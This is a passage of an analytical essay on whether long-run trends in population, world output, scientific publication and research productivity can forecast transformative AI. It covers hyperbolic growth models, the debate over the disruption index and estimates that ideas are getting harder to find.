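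The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the 1960 forecast in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his view that the curve did better than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, and that its authors mistook the conditions of their own time for permanent ones. He notes that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, he urges the same caution about AI, because progress can be fast and real without being on a path to ever faster growth.

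### How many curves does the population record contain?

A revised version of the population curve uses much more data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several periods with different patterns:

- Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about 2,800 years to grow 2.7-fold.
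- From then until about 1700, growth sped up slowly. The curve for this period reaches infinity in the year 3130.
- From about 1700 to 2000, growth was close to hyperbolic, with a singularity in 2030.
- Since 2000, the population has fallen further and further below that hyperbola.

Around 1700, the number of people added each year rose to about four times what the earlier curve implied. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the earlier pattern had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. Extrapolating from a curve that fitted the past well would therefore have produced a forecast that was too low by a factor of ten in 1700 and too high by a factor of 25 in 1960.

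The singularity date is also hard to determine from the data. Yakovenko cites a study by Johansen and Sornette, who assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and fitted a curve for each. All three curves were close to a simple hyperbola. If shifting the date by twenty years makes so little difference, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular date.

Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people around 2030. The population figure reported in the press, 8.3 billion, is already slightly higher, although he used World Bank data, which run a little below the United Nations figures. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. His curve fits the slowdown since 2000 well, but it assumes that the population's fall after 2030 will mirror its earlier rise, and the earlier data provide no test of that assumption.

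### Hanson's growth eras

Growth may consist of long periods at steady rates, separated by jumps to faster rates, rather than one accelerating curve. Hanson developed this idea in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), where he found that three kinds of economy, each growing exponentially, could account for estimates of world output over two million years.

| Era | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the era before |
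|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another era followed, output would double about every 16 days with a speed-up of 144 times, or about every 9 days with a speed-up of 246 times.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time used for industry. Hanson's fitted formula gives 6.3 years, but measured world output has grown more slowly, taking about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. At 19 years, industry was only 48 times as fast as farming, and another 48-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of nearly five months. A 246-fold speed-up would give about four weeks. All these versions predict a change greater than anyone has lived through, but the data are not precise enough to support a forecast of "days".

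In Hanson's fit, output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era before the next one took over. World output in 2019 was about 100 times its 1820 level. At 19 years per doubling, it will reach 200 times that level around 2038 and 400 times around 2057. Hanson used roughly this reasoning to suggest that a new era might begin within a century, though he called the suggestion weak.

The forecast that output will double every two weeks is weak because it rests on only two transitions. That is too few to show how much speed-ups vary or that there will be a third. Two transitions also allow other extrapolations. If industry doubles every 15 years, growth sped up by a factor of 246 in the first transition and 61 in the second, about a quarter as much. If the next factor were again a quarter as large, growth would speed up about 15 times and output would double every year. That would still be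 extraordinary, but much slower than doubling every two weeks.

Choosing the eras also takes judgment. Hanson has a reference class of two transitions, both chosen because they were spectacular. Someone who counted language, writing or printing as a transition would get different speed-ups and a different forecast.

### Roodman's model of world output

The most careful statistical treatment, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), returns to a single curve but adds random variation. It models gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

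He begins with the hyperbolic equation and adds two terms. Informally, the result is:

growth rate = s · y^B + δ + ε

The term δ stands for steady gains or losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as the wearing out of buildings and tools. ε is a random shock at every moment, such as a plague, a war or a lucky invention. In the full version, Roodman uses mathematics that economists developed for financial markets. Shocks have lasting effects, so an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on that invention.

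Fitting the model to the data gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. Exponential growth would require a B of zero, which is eleven standard errors away, so within this model the data are strong evidence against it.

Roodman then used the fitted model to simulate other possible histories. In one of 20 simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity before 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. When the model started from the 2019 economy, he calculated that the median year for reaching infinity was 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range for that median of 16 years either way. He put the probability that output would never reach infinity at about 1 in 10^69.

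He had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible, but found it almost certain. He does not take the result literally. The 16-year range reflects how precisely the data determine the median, not how far future shocks could move the actual date. It also leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong, as did von Foerster's 5.5 years.

Two stretches of history suggest that the equation leaves something out. Roodman fitted the model to data up to a given year and compared the next value with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was larger and more sudden than the model predicted. The four values since 1990 were all low in the predicted range, so growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the earlier data implied.

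In the model, that recent steadiness is the result of a run of unfavorable random shocks. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, so decades of slow growth lower its forecast for the next year only by leaving the economy smaller. On Roodman's simplified curve, which leaves out shocks, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. The doubling since 2000 implies average growth of 3.7 percent a year. The same curve gives an output of about $130 trillion for 2026, while growth of 3 percent a year from 2019 would give about $91 trillion. A few more decades of steady growth would make the curve very hard to defend.

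Roodman's case for taking it seriously anyway is mainly theoretical. In the standard economic model, growth is steady because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If technology instead depends on how much the economy produces and invests, growth tends either to accelerate or to decline. He finds no equally simple theory of why income per person in the leading economies has grown so evenly. In the United States it has risen by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though population growth there has fallen from 2.9 to 0.7 percent.

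He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than its last two centuries suggest. Output might rise far beyond present expectations, and he considers AI the most plausible cause. It might also collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. This interpretation gives little indication of timing, but it fits the evidence better than a predicted date of 2047 does.

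### One acceleration or several jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the figures for ancient times are too poor to support the claim of smooth acceleration. Scholars have censuses from Rome and China, but little evidence for most places and periods. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many of these studies use, half-jokingly acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

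Estimates of ancient population are uncertain enough that errors in them can create a false acceleration in growth or hide a real one. The US Census Bureau's collection of published estimates ranges from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for 1 CE. Depending on which estimates a researcher picks, the population grew between 17-fold and 400-fold over that period, or an average of 0.03 to 0.06 percent a year.

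For most of history, researchers estimate economic output by multiplying population by an income per person near subsistence. The long output series therefore inherit the errors in the population figures and do not independently confirm those figures.

Garfinkel also argues that one sudden jump can look like gradual acceleration. Suppose growth was slow and steady for thousands of years and then rose sharply when industry spread. A statistician who fits one smooth curve to the whole period will still find that larger economies grew faster, because the modern economy is both larger and faster-growing than all the earlier ones. To test for smooth acceleration, researchers would have to look for it within the farming era, where the data are bad. Yakovenko's results partly support Garfinkel, showing some acceleration before 1700 but also a clear break around that year.

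If a single feedback has driven growth since 10,000 BCE, a forecaster can expect it to continue unless something interferes. If growth changed because of particular events, such as the spread of farming and the use of coal, the forecaster needs a reason to expect another such event.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel's test was too strict because it required growth to rise in proportion to size, which means a B of exactly 1. He argued that B only needs to be above 0, because any positive value eventually leads to an explosion. He is right about the mathematics, but the date of the explosion depends heavily on B. The table starts from the doubling of output between 2000 and 2019 and applies the equation without shocks.

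| B | Next doubling takes | Output reaches infinity in about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 years | 2038 |
| 0.55 | 13 years | 2060 |
| 0.1 | 17.7 years | 2280 |
| 0.01 | 18.9 years | 4750 |

A value of 0.1 for B would be enough to support Roodman's reply, but it would make no visible difference to growth in the next few decades. A forecast of an explosion this century requires evidence that B is well above 0 now. Most of the evidence for a high value comes from the jump to industrial growth, and growth since 1990 is evidence against one.

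### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the ancient data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2021, he asked what modern statistics should show if computers were about to speed up growth sharply.

In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, including workers. If they replace them easily, businesses buy more computing as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If people or materials remain essential at some steps, those steps limit growth, however cheap computing becomes. If an explosion in growth is approaching, productivity should therefore be growing faster and faster, owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income, and computers and software should be making up a growing share of capital.

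Most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. The shares of capital and of information technology were rising slowly, and Nordhaus estimated that they would take about a century to reach the levels associated with an explosion in his model.

These tests don't depend on guesses about Bronze Age population or output, and researchers can repeat them as new data arrive. But they detect machines only after businesses have adopted them widely. AI could improve suddenly before any of the indicators moved, and the data end before the large AI investments of the 2020s. The results are much stronger evidence against a growth explosion already building up in the 2010s than against human-level AI later in the century.

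### Why present growth cannot last

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, objects to the common assumption that steady growth of a few percent a year is normal and that any other forecast needs special evidence. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

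He concludes that growth at today's rate can't continue for even ten thousand years, a short time compared with the age of our species. Growth was also far slower for nearly all of the past. The last two centuries are therefore unusual, and their rate of growth must end in a slowdown, a collapse, or a burst of even faster growth followed by a limit.

Karnofsky's calculation is a good reason not to regard steady growth as permanent, but it does not rule out steady growth this century. At 2 percent a year, the economy becomes 7 times as large in 100 years and 380 times as large in 300 years, both far below any limit set by the number of atoms. The calculation is consistent with the period of steady growth ending in 2040 or in the year 5000. It also does not favour an explosion over a slowdown, since either would end this unusual period.

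### From faster growth to machine intelligence

An economic series can't show that machines will think. Anyone who predicts AI from faster growth has to argue that AI would cause that growth.

In Kremer's feedback loop, more people produced more ideas, the ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. The loop broke at the last step, when richer families stopped having more children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, blames this break for the "cancelled" singularity and suggests that AI could repair it by turning money directly into researchers. Higher output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again, without the wait for researchers to be born and educated.

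Hanson makes a similar argument from the economics of labour. Wages make up most of what an economy pays for its inputs, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could make substitutes for workers, the labour supply could grow as fast as factories could produce them. He therefore considers machines that can do most human work a likely cause of his next era. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson develops the idea with growth models that include researchers as an input. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles about every 2.6 years.

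All three arguments conclude that growth may accelerate if people build such machines. To reason in the other direction and infer AI from growth, a forecaster needs independent evidence that growth will accelerate and must think that little else could cause it. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth this century a 20 percent chance on historical grounds alone and thinks AI would be involved in nine out of ten such cases. The implied chance of AI that transforms the economy in this way is 18 percent. The total chance of human-level AI could be higher, because it might arrive without explosive growth. Even if machines could do the thinking, the time needed for experiments, construction, obtaining raw materials or legal approval could still hold back growth.

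The 20 percent in this example would have to come from the series themselves, which offer little support for an acceleration this century. They show that growth has changed enormously at least once since the spread of farming, which makes another large change harder to dismiss. But they don't give a reliable date for one. The only predicted singularity date reached so far passed without a singularity, when the world population was 8.3 billion.

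## Counts of papers, scientists and citations

Counts of papers and scientists measure research more directly than population or economic output does. They go back to 1665 and show whether research has continued and how fast it has grown. Citations, the references in papers to earlier papers, may also show whether new work replaces old ideas or only adds to them.

### Price's exponential curve

In 1947 Derek de Solla Price, later a historian of science, was storing a full set of the Royal Society's journal *Philosophical Transactions* at home and stacked the volumes by decade. The heights of the 28 piles formed an exponential curve, according to *The Science of Impact*, part of a textbook on the study of science. By 1961 Price had counted journals, scientists and abstracts (short summaries of papers), and all of them had grown exponentially. In an early paper, he also found that the literature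 of a single field grew exponentially until 1880, starting from about one paper in 1760.

Pendlebury writes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price thought science had doubled in size every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. The foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of Price's 1963 book, puts growth at a factor of 100,000 in three centuries, or one doubling about every 18 years. Over 300 years, doubling every 15 years would instead give a millionfold increase, and doubling every 10 years would give a billionfold increase.

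Exponential growth also explains why 80 to 90 percent of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now, a figure given in *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021). If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, about 88 percent of all scientists in history are alive at any given time. The share would have been the same in 1800, so it doesn't show that the present is special.

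Price did not expect such growth to last, because a group that grows faster than the population eventually runs out of recruits. An online forum comment, *it's only a temporary extension before the exponential starts stagnating*, quotes his calculation that science had grown by five factors of ten, and that two more would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. This fits his doubling time of 10 to 15 years, at which a hundredfold increase takes 66 to 100 years. He therefore expected growth to turn out logistic.

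### Has growth levelled off?

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four databases of scientific literature to measure the growth rate more precisely. Dimensions covers publications from 1665, Microsoft Academic from 1800, Scopus from 1861 and Web of Science from 1900, all to 2018. A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.10 percent a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years, but separate curves for different periods fitted much better.

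| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The researchers connected these phases with early modern physics, the Industrial Revolution, a period of depressions and world wars, and the postwar decades, but they did not test those explanations.

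The levelling-off that Price predicted had not happened by 2018. Baker and Powell (2024) point out in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* that growth continued despite Price's warning that the world would run short of money and talent for research. In an article excerpted on the website Digital Scholarship, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim reach the same conclusion about publications.

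Bornmann and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve. It fitted worse than a single exponential curve for all publications and for the life sciences, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. A model with separate periods of exponential growth fitted far better than either curve in all three cases.

These tests could easily miss a recent slowdown because they use the running total of all papers ever published instead of the number published each year. If yearly output had stopped growing in 2008, the running total would still have grown by about 3.4 percent in 2018.

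Science may also not have reached Price's ceiling yet. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who found that scientists do not publish more than their predecessors did, after adjusting for the number of co-authors. More papers have therefore required more scientists. At 5.08 percent a year, the total number of papers grew about 15-fold between 1963 and 2018. If the number of scientists keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 100 times its 1963 level around 2056, an increase Price thought impossible. World population has more than doubled since 1963, which raises the ceiling but delays reaching it by only a couple of decades.

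Money sets a similar limit. In Britain, the number of publications has grown by 4.97 percent a year since 1780, while the economy has grown by only 3.05 percent a year since 1700, even with inflation included. Publications cannot forever grow faster than the economy that pays for them unless papers become cheaper relative to everything else.

### From volume to novelty

A count of papers gives the paper that reported DNA's structure the same weight as one that nobody reads. Bornmann and colleagues warn that researchers can split one result into several papers, and that nobody knows how closely growth in the number of papers matches growth in knowledge.

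The disruption index, also called the CD index, is an attempt to measure novelty from citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the work it built on. If it only extends earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is:

CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Researchers often count only later papers published within five years of the original.

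Suppose that in the five years after a paper is published, six papers cite it but none of its references, two cite it along with one of its references, and twelve cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2) ÷ 20, or 0.2. Scores range from −1, when every later paper in the count cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every one cites the paper without its references.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. Their main analysis included 22.5 million papers from Web of Science. The average score fell by 79 to 100 percent between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field, according to *科学"大减速* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. A fall of 100 percent means the average reached zero, where F and B are in balance.

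The average disruptiveness of papers can fall even if breakthroughs do not become rarer. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 105 studies, includes one that covers 41 million papers. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year. If that number stays constant while total output grows by 5.08 percent a year, the share of papers that are highly disruptive falls by 96 percent in 65 years. Research productivity may be falling if a growing number of scientists produces a constant number of breakthroughs, but breakthroughs continue to arrive.

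### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no references needs only one citation to get the index's maximum score of 1, because B and R are then zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the charts in the 2023 study omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score because of a bug in a plotting program, although the study's averages included them.

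Most entries with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked random samples of 100 and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents had references in the original documents that the databases had failed to record. Such gaps became less common over time, so early papers received too many scores of 1. When the researchers removed all papers with this score, the decline almost disappeared.

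Papers with a perfect score of 1 made up only 4.3 percent of the Web of Science sample, so they added about 0.043 to the average score. That is roughly the entire average, which Park and colleagues give as 0.040.

In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) excluded papers without references and still found a decline. In the critics' own dataset, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Applied to the original data, the critics' statistical model gave a fall of 0.082, about nine-tenths of the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

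They also faulted the data used by the critics, Holst and colleagues. About a fifth of the matched sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The critics' sample is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the data behind the original result.

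*Nature* published both the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not prove that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains large. In their published title, the critics claim that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline, which is a more modest claim than the one in their preprint.

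The evidence supports that more modest claim. Removing every paper with a perfect score goes too far, because some truly original papers, including Dennis Gabor's work on holography, cite nothing. But the remaining decline looks larger in percentiles than on the index. By Park and colleagues' own figures, a typical paper can rise from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile by gaining only 0.082 on the index, which runs from −1 to 1.

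### Does the index measure innovation?

Even with perfect data, the score can fall because more papers are published. If 32 papers cited only the references in the example above, instead of 12, the score would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, although the paper itself would receive the same citations. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that growth in the number of citations lowers scores in this way. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Park and colleagues recalculated the index without R and still found a decline. Their group also objects that Petersen's data begin in 1995, after the steepest part of the fall.

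In *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) found that patent data, too, are missing many citations, at both ends of the series. They also found that highly disruptive patents had recovered since 2008, especially in information technology.

Some studies that support the decline use no citations. A review of 105 studies by Wu and colleagues includes one that analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies found that disruptiveness also declined in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian music and Japanese woodblock prints. However, all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on the review, and many of the studies it covers use the same index or databases, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent confirmations. The results for music and prints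 also raise the possibility that later works in any established tradition look less disruptive because they have more predecessors to resemble. If so, a decline would be normal as a field matures and would not show that science as a whole is running out of discoveries.

A 2026 study in *Science* followed 12.5 million scientists and found that they produced less disruptive work as they aged, according to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise another challenge in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, which uses the study's data to rank countries. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers, compared with 26.9 percent for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citation habits of small research systems, or the replacement of international references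 with local ones. The ranking is strong evidence against comparing countries by their scores, but weaker evidence against a trend within one country or field, where citation habits may differ less.

The dispute is still open. Curry and Waltman (2026) argue in *Disruption eruption* that it shows why research on science needs open data, since outsiders cannot freely download Web of Science to check the original result. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that there were signs of a possible compromise.

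Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). In fields that publish many papers each year, the most-cited papers attract a larger share of citations, and the list of most-cited papers changes little. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones, so new ideas have trouble gaining attention. If they are right, publishing more papers can slow the spread of new ideas. But the same pattern could arise in a field whose foundations are sound and don't need replacing.

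### Papers written with language models

Language models, AI systems that generate text, weaken the connection between the number of papers and the amount of research. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study in *Science* of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Scientists who used language models posted 36 to 60 percent more manuscripts. Some of the difference may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. But if every scientist increased output by that much, the number of papers would rise as much as it normally does in six to nine years, even if the number of scientists stayed the same.

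The same article describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers that covered a wider range of AI tools. Scientists who used these tools published three times as many papers, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5 percent.

The quality of papers may also suffer. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp rise in papers that analyse open health datasets, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, writes that AI has brought journals more submissions and more errors, so checking papers has become slower and more expensive (reported by the Iranian news agency ILNA in *هوش مصنوعی انتشار مقالات را «کندتر، بدتر و گرانتر» کرده است*).

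Writing papers with language models creates a structural break in the data forecasters use. Until recently, a doubling of papers meant roughly a doubling of scientists, but in the 2020s it may mean only that papers take less work to write. Machine authors could push the number of papers past Price's ceiling, because his argument assumes that every author is a person. Citation counts would also become less comparable with earlier ones if language models influence which references authors choose.

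### What a forecaster can use

The long series is good evidence that research survives severe shocks. The total number of papers grew by 3.78 percent a year through two world wars and the Great Depression. This supports the premise that research will continue, although none of these shocks came close to destroying civilisation.

A forecast based on paper counts also depends heavily on whether growth continues. Suppose human-level AI would arrive once the total number of papers had grown by some factor. Nobody knows that factor, or whether one exists, but if it does, the arrival date would depend on how fast the total grows.

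| Required growth in total papers | Total keeps growing 5.08% a year | Yearly output stays at today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 46 years | 186 years |
| 100-fold | 93 years | 2,050 years |
| 1,000-fold | 139 years | 20,700 years |

A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of 100 about how much research a technology requires would miss its date by less than a century if scientific output keeps growing exponentially, but by more than 20,000 years if yearly output levels off. Price's argument gives good reason to expect human scientific output to level off within the next century or so, which makes long forecasts based on exponential growth unsafe.

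Neither column gives a date for any particular invention. A paper on soil chemistry adds as much to the total as one on machine learning, and the total does not show how many more papers it will take to solve a given problem.

A fall in disruption can't show when a particular problem will be solved either. The next highly disruptive paper might solve that problem or a different one, and the solution might not be disruptive at all. Larrègue and Gingras cite a study finding that most breakthroughs answer existing questions and fit the current literature. Measures of disruption also conflict within AI. In the review by Wu and colleagues, one study finds that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another finds that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020. A forecaster who relied on the patents would have expected AI to settle into small improvements just as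 language models were beginning to advance rapidly.

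## Research effort compared with results

Counts of papers and scientists show that research has grown, but they don't measure how much progress the extra work has brought. Economists therefore measure research productivity, which is the progress made per unit of research effort. They have found that progress now takes far more effort than it used to, so it may slow down when the world runs short of researchers. Machines that do research might make up the shortage, and economists now use the same equations, which relate research effort to progress, to study whether they would.

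### Growth as productivity times effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity here means the growth rate divided by research effort, so the growth rate always equals research productivity times effort. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 researchers to do the same, research productivity has halved.

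The definition treats equal percentage gains as equal progress, so raising a yield from 100 to 101 bushels counts as much as raising it from 200 to 202. The economists concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort mainly by spending. It divides a field's research budget by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. A budget of $10 million at an income of $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if part of it paid for equipment. This method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, if employers pay them less. For individual diseases, where spending figures are hard to get, the paper counts scientific publications or clinical trials instead.

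### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) report these results in the working-paper version of their study. For crops, they count only research on better seeds, and for diseases, they measure research effort by clinical trials.

| Case | Period | Effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
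| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| 469 US firms (sales) | three decades | 4 | 9 |

Progress slowed where research productivity fell by more than research effort rose. Growth in the whole economy, for example, nearly halved even though research effort rose 23-fold. Progress sped up for cotton yields and new drugs because productivity fell by less than effort rose.

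The economists measure progress in the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain. For chips, they use the number of transistors per chip, which they assume grew by a steady 35 percent a year. For diseases, they use the years of life saved by falling death rates.

The result for chips depends heavily on which companies' research counts. The main estimate includes 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. Counting their research more narrowly or more broadly gives falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, because Intel did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. This is another case of selection bias, since measuring only the later winner leaves out most of the early effort.

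The one clear exception to falling research productivity is in crop research. When the economists also count work on pesticides and herbicides, research productivity rises by 1.3 percent a year for cotton but still falls for corn, soybeans and wheat.

### Do these figures measure ideas?

Guzey wrote a long critique of the study but considers it the most influential paper in the debate over whether progress is getting harder. Much of its influence comes from the claim in its title, and that claim depends on measuring progress in percentages.

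Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. For chips, the choice of benchmark determines whether ideas appear to have become harder or easier to find. The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 150,000-fold. By that measure, ideas for better chips became much easier to find.

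The choice between absolute and proportional gains matters less elsewhere. Yields of the four crops only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, far too little to offset the growth in seed research. In the whole economy, the absolute gain per researcher still fell more than tenfold. The medical cases already measure drugs and years of life in absolute numbers, and research productivity fell there too.

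Another objection is that these outputs depend on more than research. Weather and pests affect crop yields, although the economists smooth out the yearly swings. Total factor productivity also changes when workers move to better-run firms. Established companies may now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower research productivity even if discoveries were no harder to make.

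Research productivity for the whole economy fell 41-fold. It should have held steady if new fields, such as electricity after steam power and later semiconductors and gene editing, had made up for old fields becoming harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this argument could fail if nearly all the additional researchers went into improving existing products while a constant number of people kept opening new fields as productively as ever. They think this unlikely because they know of no reason why that number would stay constant while the population grew.

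Productivity in cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each published trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. Research in a young field may therefore get easier before it gets harder, so the record of an old field may be a poor guide to a young one.

### The idea production equation

The usual explanation of falling productivity is a model in which existing knowledge affects how easily people find more:

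dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per year.
- S is the number of researchers.
- θ sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how much more researchers find when there are more of them. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.75, they make only 68 percent more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
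- φ measures how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers to make new ones. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and each further gain takes more work.

Economists first used the equation for whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) notes that researchers have since applied it to computing hardware, farming and medicine.

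Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ · S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology improves. The growth rate can then stay constant only if S^λ grows equally fast, which requires

growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1, partly because their measure of effort already allows for less talented researchers, and partly because economists have not agreed on a better value. Their estimates of 1 − φ are 0.2 for chips, about 1 for firms' sales, 3.4 for the whole economy and 7.2 for corn. Chips therefore had the mildest diminishing returns, even though research productivity in chips fell by almost 7 percent a year. It fell that fast because companies hired so many more researchers, who used up the easier improvements sooner.

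If the number of researchers stays constant, technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. Starting from a growth rate of g, technology after t years is this many times its original level:

[1 + (1 − φ) · g · t]^(1 ÷ (1 − φ))

For chips, g is 0.35 and 1 − φ is 0.2. In this model, if the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of 3-million-fold. The 3-million-fold rise would have taken about 270 years, until around 2240, so the extra researchers brought it forward by more than two centuries.

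### Three centuries with a limited supply of researchers

The result for the whole economy is much less hopeful. The table assumes an initial growth rate of 1.5 percent a year, a λ of 1, and the estimate of 3.4 for 1 − φ.

| Number of researchers | Researchers after 300 years (today = 1) | Technology after 100 years (today = 1) | Technology after 300 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5.1% a year | 4.4 million | 4.5 | 90 |
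| Grows 5.1% a year to 100 times today's number, then stays constant | 100 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| Stays constant | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

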